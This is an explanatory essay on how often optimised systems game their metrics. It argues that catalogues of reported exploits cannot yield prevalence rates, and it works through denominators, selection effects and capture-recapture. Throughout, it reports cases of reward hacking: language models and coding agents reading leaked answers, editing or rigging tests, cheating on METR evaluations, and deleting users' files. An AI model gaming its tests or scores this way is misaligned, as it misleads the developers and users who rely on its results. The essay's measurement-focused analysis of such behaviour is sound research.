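# How often optimised systems game their metrics, and whether catalogues of past exploits can tell us

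## What metric gaming is, and what a rate of it requires

Metric gaming means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. Computer scientists have seen it in programs that evolve designs, in agents that learn to play games and, more recently, in language models that write software. Any estimate of how common it is depends heavily on which cases one counts and the total one divides them by.

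For example, suppose a warehouse uses a program to plan its packers' work. The program simulates thousands of plans and keeps the one with the shortest average time between a customer's order and the scan that marks the parcel as dispatched. In the winning plan, packers scan each label as it comes off the printer and fill the box later. The average drops from three hours to two minutes. Customers don't get their goods any sooner, and some get them later, because the packers now spend the morning scanning labels.

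The planning program is an *optimiser*, a process that searches for whatever scores highest on a given measure. Other optimisers include evolutionary algorithms, which vary candidate solutions at random and keep the best of each generation, and reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as they can. The *metric* is the measure, here the time to the dispatch scan. Depending on their field, researchers also call it the fitness function, the reward or the proxy. The *true objective* is what the designers wanted the metric to stand for, here the quick arrival of goods. *Metric gaming* is scoring well on the metric in a way that fails the true objective. An *exploit* is one specific way of doing this, such as scanning empty boxes.

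Designers usually have a reason for optimising a stand-in instead of their true objective, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives two. The true objective may be too hard to specify, as with a suitably polite tone of conversation, or it may occur too rarely for an agent to learn from. Winning the dungeon game *NetHack* is so rare that researchers commonly train agents on the game's running score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters. Everyday AI development uses similar substitutes. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code.

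### Specification gaming, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Much of the literature uses other names for metric gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

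Dharna and colleagues treat *reward hacking* as a synonym and sort the cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is wrong, as with the Lego block. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a flaw that the system can exploit. For example, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk used a bug in the simulator to slide along the ground with its legs hooked together. They call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment together specify the task. Metric gaming covers both groups.

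"Reward hacking" also has a narrower sense. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some writers use the term only for exploits that arise during reinforcement learning, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation, during or after training. The difference matters for language models because a trained model gets no reward for its score on a test. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, takes cheating on METR's tests as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training. The forum post *confusion around the term reward hacking* objects that other causes are possible. For example, a sound reward might have taught the model to be persistent, and that persistence might then have led it to cheat. "Metric gaming" describes the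 behaviour without implying a cause.

Goodhart's law is wider than any of these terms. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms behind such collapses, and the simplest needs no exploit at all. Let the metric *M* equal the true objective *G* plus random noise:

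*M = G + noise*

Anyone who selects the highest *M* selects partly for lucky noise. If *G* and the noise are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of only 2. Selection alone produces this shortfall. A metric can also track its goal well in the ordinary range and badly at the extremes. The other two mechanisms are closer to gaming. In one, a direct intervention breaks the link between metric and goal, as when a teacher alters the grades. In the other, a party with its own goals works against the measure. A shortfall in the true objective is therefore weak evidence of gaming, and a study that counted every shortfall as gaming would overestimate how often it happens.

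### What does not count

Metric gaming is most often confused with ordinary poor performance. A warehouse plan that sends parcels out late and scores badly has failed without gaming its metric. The post *Specification gaming examples in AI* restricts the term to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues require both that the developers or users did not intend the action and that the action scores highly. Formal definitions include those in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) and *Correlated Proxies* (2024). *Correlated Proxies* requires the optimised behaviour to do worse on the true reward than a baseline did.

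The two-part test still leaves hard cases. One of METR's tasks allowed only a few operations from a software library. Models often used forbidden ones, and often got very high scores that way. METR could not tell whether the models had learned this as a strategy or had forgotten the instruction.

An honest bug is an error in the metric that the system has not exploited. Suppose the clock on one of the warehouse's scanners runs an hour slow, so that every parcel from that bay seems to leave an hour early. If the search then settles on plans that send every parcel through that bay, the bug has become an exploit. Developers of language models routinely have to tell the two apart. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using language models as judges to read and label records of an agent's work. Some judges examined tasks that no attempt had solved, to see whether the task was truly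 hard, its requirements vague, its environment broken or its grading faulty. Others checked whether successful solutions had exploited gaps in the tests.

Metric gaming can also be confused with solutions that are strange but good. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the company DeepMind, placed a stone on the fifth line where convention allowed only the third or fourth. Commentators thought the operator had made a mistake. The move, known as "Move 37", helped to win the game, and it was not gaming because winning was both the metric and the true objective. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to divide it. They also point out that the researcher's purpose matters. A researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximise a game score would not object to it using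 a loophole.

To count cases of gaming, we therefore need a statement of the true objective, preferably written before anyone looks at the results, but not a theory of what the optimiser understood. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly judges solutions in AI evaluations by whether they violate the evaluator's intent, regardless of any intent the model had. This test suits comparisons across decades because an evolutionary algorithm has no intent to examine.

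### Four choices behind a rate

To measure a rate of gaming, somebody has to decide what counts as one instance. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, includes tasks whose data hold no real pattern to learn. Agents frequently read the leaked answers in these tasks and used them to choose between candidate models. The judge's instructions did not count reading the answers alone as gaming if the submitted solution did not embody the leak and did no better than chance on fresh data. The rate for these tasks was 16.3%, compared with 82.5% for the family of tasks with the most gaming. Counting every look at the answers would have produced a higher figure. In a comparable case, METR counted agents that wrote code to read answers they wrongly assumed were available, while admitting that reading nonexistent answers may not be cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark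 of gaming in programming tasks, discusses the case of a model that edits a test file so that an ambiguous problem accepts all correct outputs, which could reasonably be considered good work.

Some gaming shows up only when many cases are compared. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had models act as customer service agents who were supposed to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. A model could game the ratings by leaving out the link more often for angry customers. If it omitted the link in 40% of angry conversations and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate would be 30%, the difference between the two.

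The rate of gaming depends on whether it is counted per project, per training run, per attempt or per user session. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had language models play the word game Wordle in sequences of ten games, with memory carried over and a hidden solution that the model could find. Models often needed several games to discover the exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again. If models began using the exploit at game six in half the sequences and used it in every game after that, 50% of sequences would contain gaming but only 25% of games would. The games within a sequence are also far from independent, so 200 games from 20 sequences provide much less information than 200 independent trials would.

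The **denominator** is the full set of cases, gamed or not, that the count is divided by. In epidemiology, Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency* states that everyone in the numerator of a prevalence figure must also appear in the denominator, and a University of Pittsburgh lecture describes the denominator of a rate as the population at risk. For gaming, the cases at risk are those with an *opportunity*, meaning that the metric had a flaw the optimiser could have exploited. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) calculates its rate this way. In one of its tests, half the multiple-choice questions carried a hint towards a wrong answer that the metric scored as right, and only that half entered the denominator. A model that followed 40% of the hints would have a gaming rate of 40% on this measure, but 20% over all the questions.

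An opportunity to game a metric is easy to identify when a researcher has planted the flaw. Otherwise, people often don't know about a flaw until an optimiser exploits it, so they can only guess how many opportunities there were.

A rate also has to describe a population beyond the cases observed. METR found gaming in 0.7% of the runs of o3, an OpenAI model, on a suite of software tasks called HCAST. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks, or roughly 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 gamed the metric in every run. As possible reasons for the difference, METR suggests that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, that those tasks may be harder, and that the software around the model differed. These rates are all for one model, and they differ because the populations of tasks differ. None of them is a rate for o3's ordinary users, whose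 requests don't closely resemble either suite. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, accordingly treats METR's cases as examples under particular conditions, "not prevalence estimates".

### From a flawed metric to a flawed product

Gaming can also be counted at three stages of a system's life, and the rate will usually fall from one to the next. The metric may have a flaw at the start, the optimiser may exploit that flaw during development, and the exploit may survive into the *deployed system*, meaning a system in use for its real purpose rather than in training, research or testing.

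Developers remove many exploits before release, so an exploit that appears in training may be absent from the released system. Dharna and colleagues recount how Peter Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* with a reward for seeing unfamiliar screens. The agent stayed in the first town, where moving water and flowers kept changing the screen. After Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, the agent began exploring. The project had a flawed metric and an exploit in training, but the later agent no longer used the exploit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes similar work at a larger scale. The developers removed files that could reveal the reference solution, ran the tests in a separate environment, and gave zero reward to submissions that a judge classed as successful hacks.

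Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues study gaming "during deployment", by which they mean after training, but their eight settings are tests that researchers built. A language model in real use also encounters metrics that its developers never saw, such as the unit tests in a customer's own code, so new opportunities for gaming keep arising after release.

For exploits that begin in development, the stages multiply:

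*share of systems shipped with an exploit = share with a flaw × share of those exploited × share of those where the exploit survives*

### Ten projects, four rates

In a hypothetical example, ten projects each train a system in 100 separate runs and then ship one system. Four of the ten have a metric with an exploitable flaw. In three of those four, at least one run games the metric: 2 runs in one project, 6 in another and 52 in the third. One project ships its system with the exploit still in it.

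| Rate | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of projects | 3 of 10 | How many teams will meet gaming at some point? |
| 6% of runs | 60 of 1,000 | How often does a run game its metric, flawed or sound? |
| 15% of runs with an opportunity | 60 of 400 | How often does a run exploit a flaw that is there? |
| 10% of shipped systems | 1 of 10 | How many systems in use carry an exploit? |

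All four figures are correct and come from the same data. The formula for the stages also gives the last figure, 10%, because 40% of projects have a flaw, the optimiser exploits it in three quarters of those, and the exploit survives in a third of the projects where the flaw is exploited.

Both per-run rates depend mostly on one project, which had 52 gaming runs. Without it, gaming falls from 6% to 0.9% of all runs, and from 15% to 2.7% of runs with an opportunity to game. The thousand runs come from ten projects, so the sample size for a question about projects in general is ten. Even if those ten had been drawn at random from a large population, finding one that shipped an exploit would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

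Each figure also depends on cases in which nothing went wrong: the six projects with a sound metric, the 940 runs without gaming, and the nine clean systems. For years, researchers have kept catalogues that include only reported exploits. Can anyone use such catalogues to estimate any of these four numbers for deployed systems?

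## How the catalogues of exploits were assembled

Whether a catalogue can yield a rate depends on how its cases got into it, and the cases in three large catalogues were gathered in very different ways. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collected stories from researchers who run evolutionary algorithms. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, started a public spreadsheet of specification gaming examples in 2018. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild (2026) gathers users' complaints about AI agents.

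Anyone can audit such a collection by asking whom the collectors asked for cases, what a case needed to qualify, who chose which cases to include, what was checked, and how much came from earlier collections.

### Where the cases came from

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for surprising anecdotes to mailing lists for digital evolution, the field that studies evolution inside computers. Researchers whose algorithms had behaved as expected therefore had nothing to send. The call drew 90 submissions, from which they produced a "greatest hits" collection of 32 anecdotes. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author of the article, which gave people a reason to send in good ones.

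The organisers had to ask for these stories because journals contain few of them. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons. Many scientists consider surprise too subjective for a research paper. The surprising behaviour often had nothing to do with the research question, or got in the way of answering it. By convention, authors also report their final, successful experiments as if they had run no others, and reviewers often penalise those who don't.

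The University of Tsukuba blog post *EC surprising us again* (2026) describes an exploit that could easily have gone unreported. As a warm-up for a larger study, a student evolved virtual robots and graphed the best robot's score in each generation. The curve started low, rose and levelled off, as it would in a successful run. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed that the best robot had exploited a bug in the physics simulation and was flying away.

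Lehman and colleagues suggest that a survey could measure how often researchers experience surprise, though it would still rely on self-reports. Unlike a call for anecdotes, a survey would have a denominator, because researchers with nothing odd to report could answer it too. But it could miss exploits that researchers have seen too often to find surprising.

Krakovna merged several existing lists into one and added a form for anyone to submit cases. The list had 30 examples in April 2018, and the form then brought in 20 more. By 2020 the list had around 60, according to Krakovna and colleagues. A comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a forum post about the list, mentions a number of new submissions "as a result of the recent attention", so the list's length depends partly on its publicity.

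Reward Hacking in the Wild collected existing posts instead of asking people for reports. The posts came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, and from Hacker News, LessWrong and X. The site does not republish the posts from X, so its 3,607 reports come from the other three. These sources all attract programmers and people interested in AI.

A catalogue can also depend on what a few companies choose to publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on its models, account for 21 of them, and an OpenAI blog post accounts for 3. This difference does not show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR adds that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

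### What qualified as an exploit

Lehman and colleagues chose stories that were surprising, whether or not they involved an exploit. They sorted the anecdotes into four categories: misspecified fitness functions, "unintended debugging" (in which evolution exposes a bug), solutions that exceeded the researchers' expectations, and results that resemble living nature. Only the first two categories concern exploits, and they take up 5 and 6 of the article's 27 headings, respectively. Because some headings contain several stories, each of these two categories has about eight stories, or 16 in all, if the exploits of the software-repair program GenProg count as one. The rest of the collection includes evolved dance music, a table that stayed in use for almost two decades, and digital parasites.

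One of the best-known exploits comes from Karl Sims, who in 1994 published work on virtual creatures made of connected blocks. Sims scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and hoped to see limbs or snakelike movement. Instead the creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, and falling converts this energy into speed. Some creatures somersaulted to travel further. Sims closed the loophole by giving each creature time to use up its potential energy before scoring began.

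Closing one loophole may only lead the optimiser to another. Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump, and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some grew into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the metric to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures then evolved a large head on a long, thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole high into the air, which scored nearly ten times as well as the earlier jumps.

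In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to stop planes landing on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks onto a cable, and the software slows it by adjusting the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Solutions scored well if they put little stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but almost perfect solutions appeared nearly at once. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator, where numbers too large for the computer's memory rolled over to zero. The evolved programs applied so much force that the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero and gave them a perfect score.

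Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system therefore tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever those inputs appeared. Ofria made the inputs random. The organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so many passed the test by luck. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line.

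All 16 exploits in the collection arose in research, teaching or development, and none survived into a deployed system. In the video game *NERO*, for example, robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls instead of going round them, but the developers fixed this before they released the polished game in 2005.

At least one of the 16 was not metric gaming, because a simulated robot arm reached its targets as the researchers wanted. A bug had disabled the arm's main motor, which it needed to turn towards distant targets. It reached them anyway by slowly drawing back its elbow and whipping it round until the whole robot turned.

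Krakovna includes only clear hacks and leaves out behaviour that is merely surprising. This rule comes closer to a definition of metric gaming, but applying it still takes judgement. For example, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that could tell two electrical signals apart perfectly, but only on one particular chip and at the temperature of the laboratory. It also got worse when he disabled parts that seemed disconnected. Lehman and colleagues classify the circuit as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations, whereas Krakovna lists it as specification gaming.

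Some other entries are doubtful too. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's spreadsheet stored in April 2024, includes the video game *Elite Dangerous*, one of the few entries about a product that the public was using. Computer-controlled opponents in the game began using extremely powerful weapons because of a networking fault, according to the entry's description. In another entry, an agent made a key reappear in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but according to a note, this may be an intentional feature of the game.

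### Who chose the cases and what they checked

METR says it found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations and included the 18 that seemed most interesting after a "quick and ad-hoc review". Krakovna decides which submissions meet her list's definition. Both catalogues, like the Lehman collection, consist of hand-picked cases rather than a random sample from a larger pool.

To reduce the risk of invented details, Lehman and colleagues took their stories from the scientists involved rather than from versions that had circulated by word of mouth for years. These first-hand accounts still depend on memory, and some of the events were more than twenty years old.

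Krakovna estimated early on that creating and maintaining the list had taken only about ten hours, since other people had found and summarised most of the examples. That was not enough time to repeat the experiments. Most entries cite a paper, a technical post or a video, so a reader can look up the original, but the evidence for a few is weaker. One relies on a tweet about a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back. Another relies on a comment on Hacker News.

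Details can change even when experts retell a case. The essay by Krakovna and colleagues gave the impression that the Lego-stacking arm earned more reward the higher it raised the bottom of the red block. They later explained in a comment that the arm received a fixed reward for grasping the block with its bottom face more than 3 cm up. Stacking the block upside down would have earned the same reward, but flipping it was easier. The spreadsheet gives the threshold correctly. The arm exploited the reward in either version, but readers need the correct one to understand why it flipped the block.

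Reward Hacking in the Wild describes its collection as "Reports, not verified events". A language model labelled the posts, and the site includes only those with a confidence score of at least 0.9. This threshold may remove many doubtful labels, but it doesn't show whether the user described the event correctly. For example, a programmer who thinks that an agent rigged a test may have misread an ordinary mistake.

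*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) used much stricter checks. Kumar and colleagues collected public reports of agent failures and security flaws from 17 kinds of source. They admitted a case only if they could retrieve a supporting source and quote a passage that established the event, and they set aside another 52 leads that failed this test. One person assigned the labels, and a second reviewed all 487 records. The reviewer could see the existing labels, so the paper gives no figure for how often two people would agree independently. These checks make individual records more trustworthy, but the registry still omits events that nobody disclosed.

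### Copies and repeats

The same event often appears in several places. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, almost one in five. They published rules for deciding when two reports describe the same event. Without such rules, a catalogue can grow just because people retell its most popular stories.

Krakovna's spreadsheet credits a source for each entry, which makes the copying easy to trace. Of the 62 entries in the 2024 copy, 14 cite Lehman and colleagues, whose article was already circulating in 2018, and 10 credit the writer Gwern Branwen, who kept an earlier list. Three more, Thompson's circuit and two exploits in the arcade game *Q\*bert*, credit other people but also appear in the Lehman collection. Adding the two catalogues together would therefore count 17 entries twice.

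The number of entries also does not equal the number of projects or exploits. Sims's creatures account for three entries, as does PlayFun, a program that plays old Nintendo games, while four separate exploits from one hide-and-seek experiment share a single entry.

About 25 of the 62 entries involve evolutionary algorithms and about 30 involve reinforcement learning. The rest are a mixture, including Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that won a war-game tournament two years running by exploiting loopholes in the rules. One exploit was to spend its trillion-credit budget on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. The newest entry dates from 2021, and only one entry involves a language model. The copy contains nothing about the agents that now write software, though the live list may have grown since.

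### A share of complaints

Reward Hacking in the Wild does cover those agents. Of its 3,607 reports, 217 (6.0%) are labelled "reward hacking", a share of reports that could be mistaken for a rate of reward hacking. The most common label is "overeagerness", at 43.4%, and 17.2% of reports describe destructive actions such as deleting files. A report can have several labels.

The 6.0% is a share of complaints. When an agent fixes a program properly, the user has nothing to complain about, so the session isn't among the 3,607. Nor is a session in which the agent rigs the tests and the user doesn't notice. Metric gaming is especially likely to go unnoticed because it produces a good score, whereas people soon notice missing files. To turn the 217 reports into a rate of gaming, we would need to know how many sessions the agents worked on and what fraction of the gaming led to a report.

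The percentage can also change even if agents game their metrics just as often. If developers prevented half of the other kinds of trouble, there would be 217 reports of gaming and 1,695 others, and gaming's share would rise from 6.0% to 11.3%.

The count also depends on which labels are included. Besides "reward hacking", the site has labels for "metric spoofing" (87 reports) and "test tampering" (45 reports), which both sound like metric gaming. The total remains 217 if all of these reports also carry the "reward hacking" label, but rises to 349, or 9.7% of the collection, if no report has more than one of these labels. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, an essay by the site's makers, calls all of the "over three thousand examples" reward hacking, arguing that overeager and deceptive behaviour result from the same kind of training. But that is a theory about causes,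 and an agent that deletes a user's files may not have scored well on any metric.

Kumar and colleagues tested how much a percentage of this kind depends on who reports. In 336 of their records, a generative AI agent itself took the harmful or risky action, and 24% of these involved real harm to someone. Leaving out the records from a single website raises the figure to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Across the full registry, only 5 of 285 security disclosures and research demonstrations involved real harm, compared with 179 of 202 attacks and failures seen in use. The overall percentage therefore depends mainly on the mix of reports, and they do not use the registry to estimate how often agents fail.

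## What can be calculated from a catalogue

There is a serious case for reading the catalogues as evidence that metric gaming is common. Sims's virtual creatures, the Lego-stacking robot arm and the language models that now write software all gamed their metrics, though different people built them, decades apart and with different methods. A careless designer might explain one such case, but hardly dozens. Researchers rarely publish these cases, so the known ones are probably a small part of the total. Lehman and colleagues suspect that for every anecdote they included, researchers have already forgotten others. They say such surprises are common knowledge among experienced people in their field, and conclude from the "diversity and abundance" of the stories that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception".

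Their conclusion is about surprise, and only about half of their stories involve exploits. But people make the same argument about gaming, that it must happen often because it turns up in so many unrelated places.

Even a rare event produces a long and varied list of cases when the population is large. The winners of a national lottery come from every region and every line of work, and there are new ones each year, yet almost every ticket loses. If thousands of teams run optimisers and gaming is rare, nearly all the cases will come from different teams. The variety of the cases shows that gaming isn't limited to one method or one group of careless designers, but it doesn't show what share of projects have it.

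The remark about common knowledge is better evidence than the list of stories, because experienced researchers can also remember the experiments in which nothing odd happened. But nearly all of them could have seen gaming even if it is rare. Suppose 5% of experiments involve gaming and a researcher runs 50 experiments over a career. If the experiments are independent, the chance of seeing gaming at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

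### Five factors behind one count

The number of cases in a catalogue, *C*, is the product of five factors:

*C = N × p × d × w × s*

*N* is the number of projects in the field, and *p* is the rate of gaming, the share of projects in which the optimiser games its metric. Somebody notices the gaming in a share *d* of those cases. People report a share *w* of the noticed cases in a form the collectors can find, and the collectors select a share *s* of the cases reported this way.

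In a hypothetical field of 10,000 projects, a catalogue contains 12 cases. Two very different histories could have produced it:

| | Gaming is common | Gaming is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Projects (*N*) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that game (*p*) | 50% | 0.5% |
| Projects with gaming | 5,000 | 50 |
| Share noticed (*d*) | 40% | 80% |
| Share told (*w*) | 2% | 60% |
| Share selected (*s*) | 30% | 50% |
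| *d × w × s* | 0.0024 | 0.24 |
| Cases in the catalogue | 12 | 12 |

Either history could be true. In the first column, researchers might miss most gaming because the scores look fine, and might see no reason to write up the rest. In the second, they might routinely watch videos of their best solutions and enjoy telling colleagues about the odd ones. Gaming is a hundred times as common in the first column as in the second, but a reader of the catalogue would see the same 12 stories in either case.

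We sometimes know *s* roughly. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, which makes *s* about 36% if each submission held one anecdote. METR included 18 of the more than 100 cheating solutions it had found in its own evaluations, so its *s* was below 18%. But the catalogues don't measure *d* or *w*, and their compilers did not count the projects in the field.

Guessing a range for each factor does little to narrow the estimate. If *d* is between 30% and 90%, *w* between 1% and 30%, and *s* between 20% and 50%, their product is between 0.0006 and 0.135. With 12 cases in 10,000 projects, *p* would then be between 0.9% and 200%. A share can't exceed 100%, so the three lowest guesses can't all be right, but *p* could still be anywhere from 0.9% to 100%. Where an estimate falls in that range depends almost entirely on the guesses.

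The three shares are also averages over very different exploits. Anyone who watches the video will notice a simulated robot flying away, but perhaps nobody will notice a scheduling program gaining 4% by exploiting a rounding error. Conspicuous exploits therefore make up a larger share of a catalogue than of all gaming.

A bigger catalogue doesn't solve the problem. The statistician Meng, in *The biggest enemy to reliable evidence from Data Science*, shows how little a large sample can be worth when the cases select themselves. The example is an estimate of the share of New York State's 19.4 million people who had COVID-19, based on 10,000 tests. People at high risk were more likely to get tested, and Meng supposes a correlation of only 0.005 between risk and testing. The size of a random sample that would be equally accurate is approximately

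*f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²*

where *f* is the share of people tested, here about 0.0005, and *ρ* is the correlation. The answer is about 20 people. And those 10,000 tests at least included negative results, which a catalogue of exploits lacks.

### What a count does support

One accurate account is enough to prove that a kind of gaming can happen, which helps engineers decide what to test for. Several cases with different mechanisms prove that metrics can fail in at least that many ways. Neither conclusion depends on how the collectors found their cases.

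If we know *N*, a count also gives a lower bound on the rate. We get it by assuming that people noticed, reported and selected every case, so that *d*, *w* and *s* all equal 1. In the hypothetical field, the bound is 12 in 10,000, or 0.12%. The 12 cases must be genuine and distinct. If two are copies of other entries and one is a legitimate solution, the bound falls to 0.09%. If the field had only 5,000 projects, 12 valid cases would give a bound of 0.24%.

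A lower bound can be enough to make a decision. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers have been able to voluntarily report incidents to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Between January 1988 and December 1994, the system received 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their altitude. That was enough to show that altitude overshoots deserved attention, even without knowing the true total.

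For deployed systems, however, the catalogues of exploits give very weak lower bounds. None of the 16 exploits in the Lehman collection survived into a deployed system, so its lower bound is zero. The true rate could still be high, because the call for anecdotes went mostly to researchers. Reward Hacking in the Wild covers agents in real use and labels 217 of its reports as reward hacking. If all 217 labels were correct and the agents had worked on 100 million sessions, a figure chosen only for illustration, the lower bound would be about two sessions in a million.

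Under a stronger assumption, a catalogue can also show how common two types of exploit are relative to each other. Write *r* for the product *d × w × s*. For types A and B in the same field, *N* cancels out:

*C_A / C_B = (p_A / p_B) × (r_A / r_B)*

If two types of exploit are equally likely to be reported, the ratio of their counts equals the ratio of their rates. The Lehman collection has about eight stories of misspecified fitness functions and about eight in which evolution exposed a bug, so on that assumption the two are about equally common. But a bug that lets a robot fly may be much easier to notice, and funnier to retell, than a fitness function that rewards a slightly wrong way of walking. If bugs were four times as likely to end up in the collection, misspecified fitness functions would be four times as common as bugs. The organisers may also have chosen similar numbers of each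 because they wanted a balanced article.

### Why a rising count need not mean a rising rate

A catalogue can grow because any of the five factors has grown. Suppose that gaming occurs in 10% of 10,000 projects a year and that 1.2% of those cases reach a catalogue, which then receives 12 cases a year. Some years later there are 40,000 projects a year, better methods have cut gaming to 5%, and publicity has doubled the share of cases that reach the catalogue to 2.4%. The catalogue now receives 48 cases a year, four times as many as before, even though the rate of gaming has halved.

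Aviation has a real example of such growth. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the system received about 400 reports a month when it began and 8,841 a month in 2023, a 22-fold increase. Reporters can now submit online, and some reports arrive automatically from other safety programmes, so the increase does not mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous. The number of reports can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. It dropped by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded many aircraft.

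A catalogue can stop growing even while systems continue to game their metrics. The newest entry in the 2024 copy of Krakovna's spreadsheet dates from 2021, yet METR's tests in 2025 found plenty of gaming. People may have stopped adding to the list, or stopped finding exploits surprising enough to submit.

### Estimating the cases that nobody listed

Statisticians do have a method for estimating how many cases are missing from a list. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch 40 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 30 fish and find marks on 6. Marked fish make up a fifth of the second catch, so they probably make up about a fifth of the lake's population, which must then be about 200. The method is called *capture-recapture*, and its simplest formula is

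*estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / overlap*

where *n₁* and *n₂* are the sizes of the two catches and the overlap is the number of fish in both. Here it gives 40 × 30 / 6 = 200.

Two catalogues can take the place of the two catches. If one lists 20 exploits, the other lists 30, and 6 appear in both, the formula gives an estimated total of 100. Together the catalogues contain 44 different exploits, so 56 would be missing from both.

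The formula assumes that the catalogues are independent, meaning that an exploit's presence in one doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. Copying breaks this assumption. If the compilers of the longer catalogue copy nine more entries from the shorter one, it grows to 39 entries and the overlap grows to 15. The estimate falls from 100 to 52, although the actual number of exploits hasn't changed.

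Krakovna's spreadsheet has 62 entries, 17 of which also appear among the 32 anecdotes in the article by Lehman and colleagues. If each anecdote counts as one entry, multiplying the sizes of the two collections and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of about 117 cases. This method assumes that the collections were compiled independently, but 14 of the 17 shared entries cite the article as their source. Removing those 14 leaves 48 entries in the spreadsheet and an overlap of 3, which raises the estimate to 512. That figure isn't reliable either. An overlap of 4 would reduce it to 384, and Krakovna might have found some of the 14 cases without the article. The two collections also accept different kinds of case, so many entries in one could never have appeared in the other.

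Independent collectors would still tend to find the same striking exploits. Suppose there are 200 exploits, of which 50 are striking and 150 are dull. Two collectors working separately each find 40% of the striking exploits and 2% of the dull ones. Each then has 23 exploits, and about 8 appear in both collections. The formula gives 23 × 23 / 8, or about 66 exploits, a third of the true number.

Capture-recapture can at best estimate the number of reportable exploits, because exploits that nobody has noticed can't enter any catalogue. Calculating a rate also requires the total number of projects. Assuming one exploit per project, 100 exploits would mean a rate of 10% in a field of 1,000 projects and 0.1% in a field of 100,000.

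### Reports of drug side effects

Medicine has long experience with reports that lack a denominator. In the United States, doctors, pharmacists and patients can voluntarily report suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must normally pass on any reports they receive. The reports go into a database called FAERS, which the FDA is now merging into a wider system.

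The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* warns that the reports "cannot be used to estimate the incidence of these events". Many side effects go unreported, and publicity or a drug's time on the market can affect how many people report them. Nobody has verified that the drug in a report caused the event. One report may list several drugs and reactions without linking any drug to any reaction. Common drugs appear often partly because many people take them. The FDA attributes the rise in the number of reports mainly to better reporting.

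Researchers have measured how much this kind of system misses. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that used intensive data collection to find side effects in hospitals or general practice. In the median study, 94% of these side effects had never reached the official reporting system, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

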